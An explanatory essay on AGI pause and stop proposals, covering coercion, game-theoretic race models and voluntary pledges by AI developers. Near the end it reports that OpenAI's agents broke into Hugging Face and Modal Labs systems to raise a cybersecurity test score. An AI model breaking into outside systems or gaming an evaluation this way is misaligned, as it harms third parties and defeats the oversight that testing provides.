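# Wishing that AGI development would stop and forcing others to stop: what each requires and costs

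## Wanting AGI development to stop, and making others stop

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some researchers use a stricter definition. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reserves the term for a system with every human cognitive capability, and in January 2026 he put the chance of one by 2030 at 50%, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and most proposed bans name superintelligence, not AGI. Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Training and running these models takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which can be measured in operations or chips. The chips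 come from few suppliers, so compute is the part of AI development that outsiders can most easily control.

People usually want development to stop because they fear losing control of the result. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives the basic argument in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Making AI safe takes time. If developers move to a new generation of systems before they know how to keep it safe, they may at some point build systems that kill or disempower everyone. Others want a stop because they worry about bioweapons, mass unemployment or the power that AI could hand to a few. Any effective stop, whether voluntary or forced, means losing AI's benefits and enduring other dangers while AI is held back. Force adds the harms of enforcement, such as surveillance, concentrated power and the risk of war.

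A stop has no set end, a pause is meant to be lifted, and pacing slows progress without halting it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down, which is a call for pacing. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic had earlier called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. That is a weaker position still, because one can want the option without wanting to use it now.

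### What a preference leaves open

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate pausing work on bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too, to give regulation and society time to catch up. "I think so," he said, but he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West is "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Wright commented that Hassabis's answer is easy to give because nobody expects all the competitors to agree any time soon.

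Wright is right about the logic, whatever one thinks of Hassabis's sincerity. Chang's question supplied the hard part as a premise. There are at least four outcomes to rank here:

- every developer continues;
- some stop and others continue;
- all stop by their own choice;
- all stop because somebody compels the unwilling.

Hassabis preferred everyone choosing to stop over everyone racing, and he saw little value in only some stopping. His answer did not address a forced stop. One person can consistently rank a forced stop just behind a voluntary one, while another can rank it last, below a race, because she thinks force would do more harm than the AI. Both would have given Chang the same answer as Hassabis. Preferring that everyone stop therefore doesn't commit a person to any particular way of achieving it.

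Wanting AGI development to stop is not enough to stop it. If the head of every frontier developer wanted to stop but waited for the others, all of them would continue, and their training runs would be the same as if none of them cared. ABC News noted that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. Competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump hold them back.

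The wish for AGI development to stop is nevertheless common among the people who run these companies, and it has become more common. According to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, people who feared extinction from AI had long favored not speeding the technology up, but they dismissed or ignored proposals to actively slow it down. By September 2026, the heads of rival companies were publicly endorsing a slowdown. Not everyone agreed, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described a split over whether to coordinate one.

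### From preference to force

Between the private wish and an air strike lie a number of intermediate positions, and most serious proposals occupy one or several of them.

An engineer who hopes the whole field will stop but keeps working on the next model has a private preference. Public persuasion is an attempt to spread that preference. An Anthropic researcher did this in September 2026 when he resigned with a warning about the threat AI poses to humanity, shortly before the company heads spoke up.

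In a unilateral stop, one developer stops regardless of what the others do. Carlsmith describes two forms of unilateral restraint: "burning a lead", where a developer far enough ahead uses its margin for safety without falling behind, and "dropping out of the race", where it accepts falling behind. The nearest recent example is much milder than either, because it slows development rather than stopping it. Anthropic announced in late 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

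A conditional pledge is a promise to stop or slow if named others verifiably do the same. Amodei came close to making one on 6 December 2026, when he wrote that the US industry should not pause except as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that the freeze would also have to be verifiable. A statement like this becomes a pledge when the speaker also promises what his own company will do once others meet the condition.

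In a verified agreement, willing parties sign and then let others check their compliance. Verification can include anything from inspectors to records of chip use. Amodei bases his approach on the Cold War treaties that capped both sides' missiles while leaving them a deterrent.

Up to this point, a developer that refuses to stop can carry on and face only some public disapproval. If every capable developer chose to stop, with no penalty threatened for continuing, that would be a universal voluntary stop.

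A government can use domestic law against holdout companies, those that refuse to stop. Carlsmith would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards, and he compares this with the safety cases that governments already demand for nuclear power and commercial flight. Such a law doesn't bind holdout states, meaning states that refuse to stop and that can build AGI themselves or host companies that can. Other states can press a holdout state by denying it supplies. In a 2024 essay that Carlsmith quotes, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei's aim was to give the coalition an advantage in AI, but Carlsmith points out that the same arrangement could enforce a slowdown.

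The last options are sabotage and armed force. Carlsmith cites Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), who hope that states will restrain one another by sabotaging, or threatening to sabotage, each other's frontier projects. He finds this approach "dangerously unstable". For armed force, he gives the example of states agreeing to build their data centres in places and ways that leave them open to attack, so that each could strike the others' centres if cooperation broke down.

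These positions need not come in sequence. A government can impose export controls without anyone first asking the target to stop, while a law can result from years of persuasion.

### What counts as coercion

Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, briefly defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Coercion can be physical or volitional. Physical coercion acts on the body, as when a jailer locks someone in a cell. Volitional coercion works through the victim's own choice, as when a robber threatens to kill someone unless they hand over their money. A cyberattack that disables a data centre resembles physical coercion, since it leaves the developer nothing to decide. A fine for exceeding a training limit is volitional coercion.

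Most modern discussion of threats goes back to a 1969 article by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions, all of which must hold. With a government as the coercer, an AI company as its target and a very large training run as the forbidden act, they read as follows:

1. The government aims to keep the company from choosing to do the run.
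2. It communicates a claim to the company.
3. The claim indicates that, if the company goes ahead, the government will bring about some consequence that makes the run less desirable to the company than not doing it.
4. The company finds the claim credible.
5. The company does not do the run.
6. Part of its reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

Suppose a company wants everyone to stop developing AGI and is waiting for a law that binds its rivals. Under Nozick's sixth condition, the law would not coerce this company, because the penalty plays no part in its reasons for stopping. The same law would coerce a competitor that stops only for fear of the fine. So a general ban might coerce far fewer developers than it binds, if executives mean what they say about a general stop.

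The fifth condition implies that a threat is not coercion if the target defies it, and Nozick's focus on threats leaves out direct force. Other philosophers, including Grant Lamond, count both direct force and failed attempts as coercion. Their usage suits this subject better because sanctions on a state that builds AGI anyway still have costs. Here, coercive prevention means stopping unwilling developers by penalties, denial of supplies, sabotage or armed force, or by threatening these.

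Threats can also be hard to tell from offers. To threaten someone is to propose making him worse off than a baseline if he refuses, while to make him an offer is to propose making him better off if he accepts. But the baseline may be what normally happens or what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Nozick counted it as a threat because the slave himself would prefer the moral baseline.

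Chips raise the same problem. Suppose a coalition tells a country that it may buy advanced chips if it accepts limits on its AI projects. If the country was buying them freely last year, the coalition is threatening to cut it off. If the country has been under an embargo for a decade, the same proposal looks like an offer, unless the country had a right to trade all along. The philosopher David Zimmerman would probably call even the second case coercive, because he held that an offer is coercive when the party making it actively keeps the other from something better.

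Philosophers disagree about whether a legitimate threat can be coercive. On moralised accounts such as Alan Wertheimer's, only wrongful threats are coercive. On non-moralised accounts, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces just as a robber does, but is justified in doing so. The non-moralised usage is more useful for comparing policies, because calling a ban coercive then leaves open whether it is right.

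It also fits an older view of law. Aquinas held that law contains both a rule for human acts and the power to coerce. In the twentieth century the legal theorist Hans Kelsen argued that force distinguishes law from other social orders, because the state carries out its sanctions against the individual's will, by physical means if necessary. Hobbes argued that without a power over both parties, whoever performs his side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other will follow. A statute against training superintelligence is therefore a use of force in the ordinary sense, even if every company obeys it and officials never seize a chip.

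### Voluntary for whom?

Suppose the United States and China freely negotiate a treaty against training models above a certain size. Each government must then stop its own companies from training them, and a company that objects will face fines or seizure of its equipment, as it would under a domestic law. A third country that never signed may be unable to buy chips. An advocate who calls this plan "a voluntary international agreement" is describing only how it applies to the two governments. It coerces the objecting company, and the third country has good reason to call it coercive too.

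Antitrust law can also hinder a voluntary stop. According to Lawfare, if rival American companies agreed to pause, a court might treat the pause as a restriction of output, which the law forbids outright.

Carlsmith describes a range of agreements between states, from one country gaining enough power to impose restraint on the rest of the world to a "fully voluntary" agreement that every country joins by choice. He doubts that every country would join voluntarily, since even in optimistic scenarios a country like North Korea would probably not sign. He thinks the key question is whether the United States and China both join willingly or a coalition that includes one of them has to press the other.

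He also cautions that the meaning of "voluntary" gets muddled when both sides use rewards and threats, and that what matters is "the full set of incentives". Amodei's 2024 coalition, for example, would withhold chips from its adversaries, build military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its strategy. Diplomats would say that a government that signed up after some years of this had joined voluntarily, but Zimmerman would have doubted it. His caution also weakens the common objection that China will never agree. That may be a fair forecast about an agreement made without pressure, but it is a poor guide to the chances of restraint from a mix of pressure and self-interest. In Amodei's forecast of December 2026, the democracies constrain China with security and export measures, while China limits its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's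 rule.

### Questions to ask of a proposal

Because the same label can cover such different arrangements, it is more useful to ask how a proposal works, including who must stop. That may be one company, all the companies in one country, or every developer in the world that could build the system. Hassabis's answer applies only to the worldwide group, and Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to a single company.

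A proposal to make others stop AGI development should specify what they must stop. The options that Amodei laid out in September 2026 differ greatly in scope. He thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. None of these would stop AGI development. The proposal should also specify whether safety research and harmless applications may continue, and what would allow the forbidden work to resume.

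Making others stop requires someone to check that they have. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators continuing access to frontier companies, much like that of employees, with offices, badges and laptops. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Such evaluators can report only on companies that let them in, and a secret state project would not admit them.

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, other developers are told and pause related work, and all resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. In the first of the paper's four versions of this scheme, a developer that refuses to pause faces only public pressure. If a law required the pause, that developer would face whatever penalty the law attached. If the developer were a foreign state,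 someone would have to decide whether to cut off its supply of chips or go further.

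## Why developers who would prefer a general stop may keep going

If all developers wanted a stop, they would sometimes stop voluntarily, and nobody would need to cut off a holdout's chips. Their shared wish is enough when each developer prefers a world where all stop to one where all race, would rather stop than race if it knew the others had stopped, and is confident enough that the others will stop. In his answer in Davos, Hassabis left open whether the last condition holds.

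Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has one model for developers who would stop if they were confident the others would too, and another for developers who would keep going to gain an advantage if the others stopped.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual betrayal. The AI race is usually described the same way, with rushing to build AGI as betrayal and going slow as silence. In this account, both sides already want general restraint, so wanting it doesn't change what they do. They will stop only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for rushing.

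In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best to hunt whatever he expects the other to hunt. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing only his own choice, but both hunters prefer the stag. In a race of this kind, two developers who want to stop will do so without any threat of punishment if they trust each other, and will race if they don't.

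In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use one inequality to determine whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a game in which mutual restraint can hold. Two countries each develop AGI at a baseline or accelerated pace. The first to reach it receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control or war. Each has an even chance of coming first if they move at the same pace. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain exceeds c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual restraint is an equilibrium alongside mutual acceleration.

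Suppose that coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. The temptation to accelerate is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma unless they put the shared harm from acceleration above 3. Abraham and colleagues assume that a second accelerating country adds no danger beyond what the first has already caused, so mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however great the harm.

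### Grace's case against the arms-race comparison

The researcher Katja Grace argued in 2022, in the AI Impacts essay on slowing down AI, that people who call AI development an arms race have picked the wrong game. She compared three. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units of goods. In a "suicide race", if anyone builds, both players lose everything. A "safety-or-suicide race" has a 50% chance of that disaster, and otherwise follows the rules of the arms race. Her rules give a player these average payoffs:

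| Game | Neither builds | You alone build | Rival alone builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, each developer does better by building, whatever its rival does. In the suicide race, building always leaves a developer worse off, so a rival's project is no reason to start one. The safety-or-suicide race is a stag hunt, in which each developer does best by making the same choice as its rival. With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 45% and a stag hunt from 45% to 90%. Above 90%, building is a mistake even if the rival builds.

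Grace says she made the numbers up, and she concludes only that it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general formula for the dividing line. Let W be the gain from building safely before anyone else, D the loss if the AI destroys everyone, and zero the value of nobody building. Building while the other side refrains is then a losing bet if the probability of doom exceeds W / (W + D). The dividing line is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

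The post adds that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of disaster at 10% or more, so a deal should be possible by their own estimates. At a 10% risk, that follows only if they think disaster would be at least nine times as bad as success would be good, and nobody has asked them whether they do. One commenter pointed out that fast success might let someone who would otherwise die of old age live more or less forever. For someone who thinks success would be as good as disaster would be bad, restraint makes sense only if the risk is above 50%, even with a trustworthy rival.

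### How much trust a stop requires

Carlsmith gives an example with less extreme assumptions. If you build superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance that you hold power in the resulting world order. If your rival builds it first, there is a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance that the rival holds power. If neither of you rushes, the risk of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting order lies somewhere between yours and theirs.

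To find out how much trust this race requires, one has to put values on the outcomes. The values here are assumptions for illustration and do not come from Carlsmith: your own order is worth 1, the rival's 0.5, a mixed one 0.75 and extinction 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to win. Your expected payoffs are:

| | Rival goes slow | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slow | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
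| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35 |

If the rival goes slow, you gain 0.175 by going slow too. If the rival rushes, going slow costs you 0.15. Neither choice is best in both cases, so this is a stag hunt. Let p be the probability you give to the rival's going slow. Going slow pays when

0.675p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.5p + 0.35(1 − p),

which simplifies to 0.175p > 0.15(1 − p), or p > 0.15 / 0.325. That is about 46%. A developer that gives its rival even odds of restraint should hold back, and one that gives it 40% should rush, although both developers want exactly the same thing.

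The 46% depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. The same calculation for Grace's safety-or-suicide race gives 80%, so a race can be a stag hunt and still require more trust than rivals usually have. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the stag hunt a "trust dilemma" and note that the required probability falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with a mutual race. They infer that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

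If both sides in the example reason this way, each thinks its own project is the safer one, and they cannot both be right. If they compared evidence and agreed that the risk was 55% whoever won, the confidence each needed would drop from 46% to 33%. Sharing evidence about the danger can therefore reduce how much they need to trust each other.

Other changes, such as a lower risk from rushing, would turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma. If you believed that your own project carried a 25% risk, rushing against a slow rival would be worth 0.75, more than the 0.675 from mutual restraint. The same would happen if slowing down did little to reduce the risk. If the risk stayed above one third even when neither side rushed, each would do better by rushing while the other held back. A stop is therefore easier to maintain when developers expect the extra time to make AI safer.

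Hatred of the rival can have the same effect. Suppose a developer considered the rival's order no better than extinction and valued the mixed order at 0.5, halfway between the rival's order and its own. Mutual restraint would then be worth 0.45 to that developer, less than the 0.5 from rushing alone.

Carlsmith notes that restraint can also be the only sensible choice, if your rushing adds to the danger that a rival's rushing already creates. Suppose that both projects reach superintelligence and that humanity survives only if both turn out safe. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are safe is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the payoff from rushing is 0.15 even if a mixed order results. Going slow against a rushing rival is better, with a payoff of 0.2.

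### Unequal rivals and repeated choices

So far neither developer has had a lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that may differ in capability. Each either pauses or races, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control. With equal states, a winner-takes-all contest and little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas make racing the only stable outcome if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a stag hunt, where each does best to match the other's choice. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage shrinks by 30%, the 1.6 threshold drops to about 0.8. This suggests that a credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could do as much for a stop as greater fear of superintelligence.

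When one developer has a lead, the result can be what Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", which occurs in neither of the classic games. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Assurances from the leader won't change this, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause. The laggard would stop only if it came to see the danger as greater or the prize as smaller, or if it faced a penalty for racing.

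Real developers also choose repeatedly whether to race. In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who care enough about the future can sustain restraint by threatening to race forever after the first breach. But AGI ends the game, leaving no later round in which to punish whoever built it. Abraham and colleagues therefore give each round some chance of producing AGI and let both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. When AGI seems remote, those returns matter most, and restraint can last if they are higher when both countries hold back than when both accelerate. As AGI comes closer, the threat of future punishment counts for less, so restraint in a prisoner's dilemma is hardest to sustain when it matters most. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks that accumulate over time could ease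 this problem somewhat by creating conditions for cooperation.

### More than two developers

A developer's confidence that all the others will stop should fall quickly as the number of developers grows. Suppose a general stop fails if even one developer continues, and each of the others will stop with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. With five others, the chance that all of them stop is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With ten, it is about 0.35.

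If a single rusher does as much harm as the rival in Carlsmith's example, a developer should still stop only if it sees at least a 46% chance that all the others will. If it thinks each of them is 90% reliable, it should stop when there are five others but not when there are ten, because the chance that all ten stop is only about 35%. Each of the ten would have to be about 93% reliable to justify stopping. The others can make the same calculation and conclude that they should rush, which means the 90% estimate was too high to begin with. The agreement can therefore collapse without anybody changing their mind about whether a general stop would be good.

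Assuming that developers decide independently is pessimistic, though. Five American companies under one statute will mostly stop or continue together, so they count as closer to one developer than five. A frightening accident could also change all their decisions at once. The number of developers that matter may also be small. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by arguing that few states have the compute and talent for superintelligence, though they expect that more players would leave less room for a stop.

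The number of developers able to build superintelligence could grow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects presumably had far less compute than a frontier developer, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. They also warn of the "unilateralist's curse". When many developers judge separately whether a system is safe enough to build, the least cautious one decides for everybody, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one is badly wrong.

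### Developers who do not see the payoffs this way

Both games assume that the players would like everyone to slow down. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, denied that this describes the AI industry. He said that too many of the players do not believe in the risks, or do not care about them, and do not want to slow down. He thought they would welcome the news if Anthropic dropped out, and would hire its people. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the field.

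Karnofsky has an interest in this conclusion, since it excuses Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, from stopping. It is also somewhat dated, now that Altman and Musk have joined Amodei in calling for a slowdown. But he was right that the games leave some people out. Rendall and colleagues quote two who don't sound as if they are waiting for assurance that others will stop: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who wrote in August 2026 about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump, who proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

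A developer that thinks the risk is negligible rushes whatever its rival does. If every extinction probability in Carlsmith's example is set to zero, rushing is worth 1 against a slow rival and 0.75 against a rushing one, while restraint is worth 0.75 and 0.5. Proof that its rivals had stopped would only encourage this developer to rush. It gets 0.75 whether both sides rush or both go slow, so if it loses anything by delay, it prefers the race to a general stop. Carlsmith observes that such an actor is in neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma.

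Information could still change a developer's choice. Grace compares building AGI to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty because nearly everyone can see that it is a bad idea. If building AGI were as plainly bad for the builder, good evidence of this would be enough to stop developers without an agreement. But the evidence would have to be strong and the developer willing to look at it, and only force will stop a developer that is unwilling.

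Karnofsky described someone who would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever. Evidence of the danger would not stop this person, who already believes in it. Assurance that competitors will stop would not help either, because having no competitors improves the odds of winning. A large enough penalty might work, and otherwise someone would have to take away the means of building AGI.

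A developer that trusts only its own safety work is harder to dismiss, because it takes the danger seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the reasoning: if careful companies knew how to make AI safe, people who fear AI would want them to build it before careless companies do. Suppose such a developer puts its own risk at 5% and its rival's at 60%. Rushing while the rival goes slow is then worth 0.95 to it, compared with 0.675 for mutual restraint, so it would rush even if it were sure the rival would go slow. It should prefer mutual restraint only if it comes to put its own risk above 32.5%. A failed test of its system by outsiders could raise its estimate that far, but a developer that explains away every bad result will stop only if others force it to.

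A developer that rushes may be making a mistake even by its own standards. Grace built a model in which unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival is racing flat out, and half of one side's safety work also makes the other side's AI safer. The developer's best choice in this model is to put everything into safety and give up any chance of coming first, because it is better for the rival to win with some safety than for the developer to win with almost none. This result depends on the 50% spillover, which a secretive or contemptuous rival would reduce.

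Mistaken beliefs about a rival are the most hopeful case, because correcting them can lead a developer to stop without threats or a change in either side's goals. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it builds. If it learned that the true chance of China building one was 5%, it would hold back.

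Developers may well overestimate how likely their rivals are to race. According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. However, Roussel and colleagues mention a roadmap to superintelligence from the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, backed by more than $53 billion, though a company's ambitions are not government policy. Public behavior is also poor evidence about secret projects, so correcting the estimate depends partly on verification.

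Acting on a false belief of this kind can soon make it true. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing raises the chance that opponents race. If the United States rushed because it wrongly thought China was rushing, it would give China a good reason to start. Threats are a poor remedy, since China could take them as further proof of American intentions. Grace suggests an easier one: if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining its own developers, China can propose that both countries slow down, and the United States should accept.

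## Stopping by choice: what it takes and what it costs

Developers can stop, or at least slow down, without anyone threatening them. Employees can persuade their company to stop, or a company can stop alone, pledge to stop if its rivals do, or agree with other companies to stop together. People in the industry tried or proposed a mild version of each in 2026.

### Persuasion and professional norms

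Persuasion works mainly on the people who build AI. Few engineers can train a frontier model, so a company whose engineers think a project is reckless has to change their minds, replace them or give up the project.

Biologists once voluntarily halted a line of research. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until the hazards were understood. No law required anyone to comply, but by most accounts laboratories everywhere did. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume.

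The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments required biologists to give up fairly little. It lasted about seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment, which left them plenty of other work. Most of them relied on public grants and had no product to sell. A frontier AI developer that stopped would be giving up its main business.

An appeal to AI companies did much worse. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks from technology, published a letter calling on all AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused, and the institute acknowledges in its *Statement* (2026) that the letter "was not heeded". Musk signed it and founded an AI company the same year. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes the letter's failure to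 the same lack of assurance that prevents cooperation in a stag hunt, since no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying such weak models would have revealed little about how to make powerful AI safe. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If weak models were the obstacle, the same appeal should do better now that models act as agents and sometimes deceive, but more capable models will not remove the obstacle if Felstead is right about what it is.

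A total of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down, and they did not promise to stop work themselves.

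John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that each developer sees the need, knows the others see it, and knows the others know this about it. This could matter a good deal to developers who would hold back if they expected others to. Some signatories wanted more than tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

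Companies can also spread norms through hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that cost a company less than the recruits they attract are worth, such as publishing risk reports. It is much less plausible for a halt in frontier training, which would cost a company far more and end the work that many recruits come to do.

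When people try to persuade others to stop, most of the losses fall on those who speak up. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Anthropic could carry on without him. Failure can be hard to notice because signatures and sympathetic statements may multiply while training continues on schedule, so the training schedule is the better measure of success.

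### Stopping alone

A company can stop on its own without anyone's consent. What it gives up depends on how far ahead it is, and Carlsmith's two forms of unilateral restraint differ in the size of that lead.

A developer with a six-month lead could in principle spend almost all of it making its next system safer and still finish first. It would have to know how large its lead was, keep rivals from stealing the model, and resume development before the lead ran out.

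No company seems to have much of a lead to give up by pausing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October 2026 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*), but by 17 November it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). The true gaps may be wider, because companies have stronger models that they haven't released, but a leader can't safely pause if it can't tell how far ahead it is.

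Countries may not have enough of a lead either. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he points out that the US lead over China is far shorter than that.

A developer that stops working on AGI no longer adds to the danger or presses its rivals to hurry, but it loses future sales, influence over the rules and probably many of its staff, whom its competitors would be glad to hire. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, acknowledges that one lab could pause immediately but says this would probably accomplish much less than a joint pause. It would change which lab leads without starting the wider public deliberation that the essay describes as missing.

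That argument is convenient for Anthropic, and it leaves out the effect on opinion. If a leading company gave up billions because it thought its product too dangerous, it would give people evidence of the danger that no essay can. Lifland wants something like this from the United States. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. The US government would be pausing unilaterally, but it would be forcing any American company that disagreed to pause too.

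AI companies have tended to weaken their promises to stop unilaterally as competition has grown. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind the dangers of its models. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that it made little sense to bind itself while competitors went ahead. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic has gone back and forth on the value of slowing down unilaterally.

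Amodei made a new promise of this kind in November 2026. He believes that AI can be built safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not specify what evidence would change the company's mind, or let anyone outside it decide, so the promise depends on the company's willingness to question its own belief. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

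Accidents have done more than policies to make companies stop. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The pause was unilateral, but it came after the damage, and OpenAI soon resumed training.

### Pledging to stop if others do

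A conditional pledge is supposed to spare a company the losses of stopping alone. The clearest one comes from the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, whose Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote the June essay. "We expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause," they wrote, subject to these conditions:

- Systems exist that let frontier developers verify that others around the world have actually stopped or slowed.
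- Those systems also ensure that a bad actor could not use a coordinated slowdown to jump ahead in secret.
- Other developers at or near the frontier also slow down or pause, in a way that others can verify.

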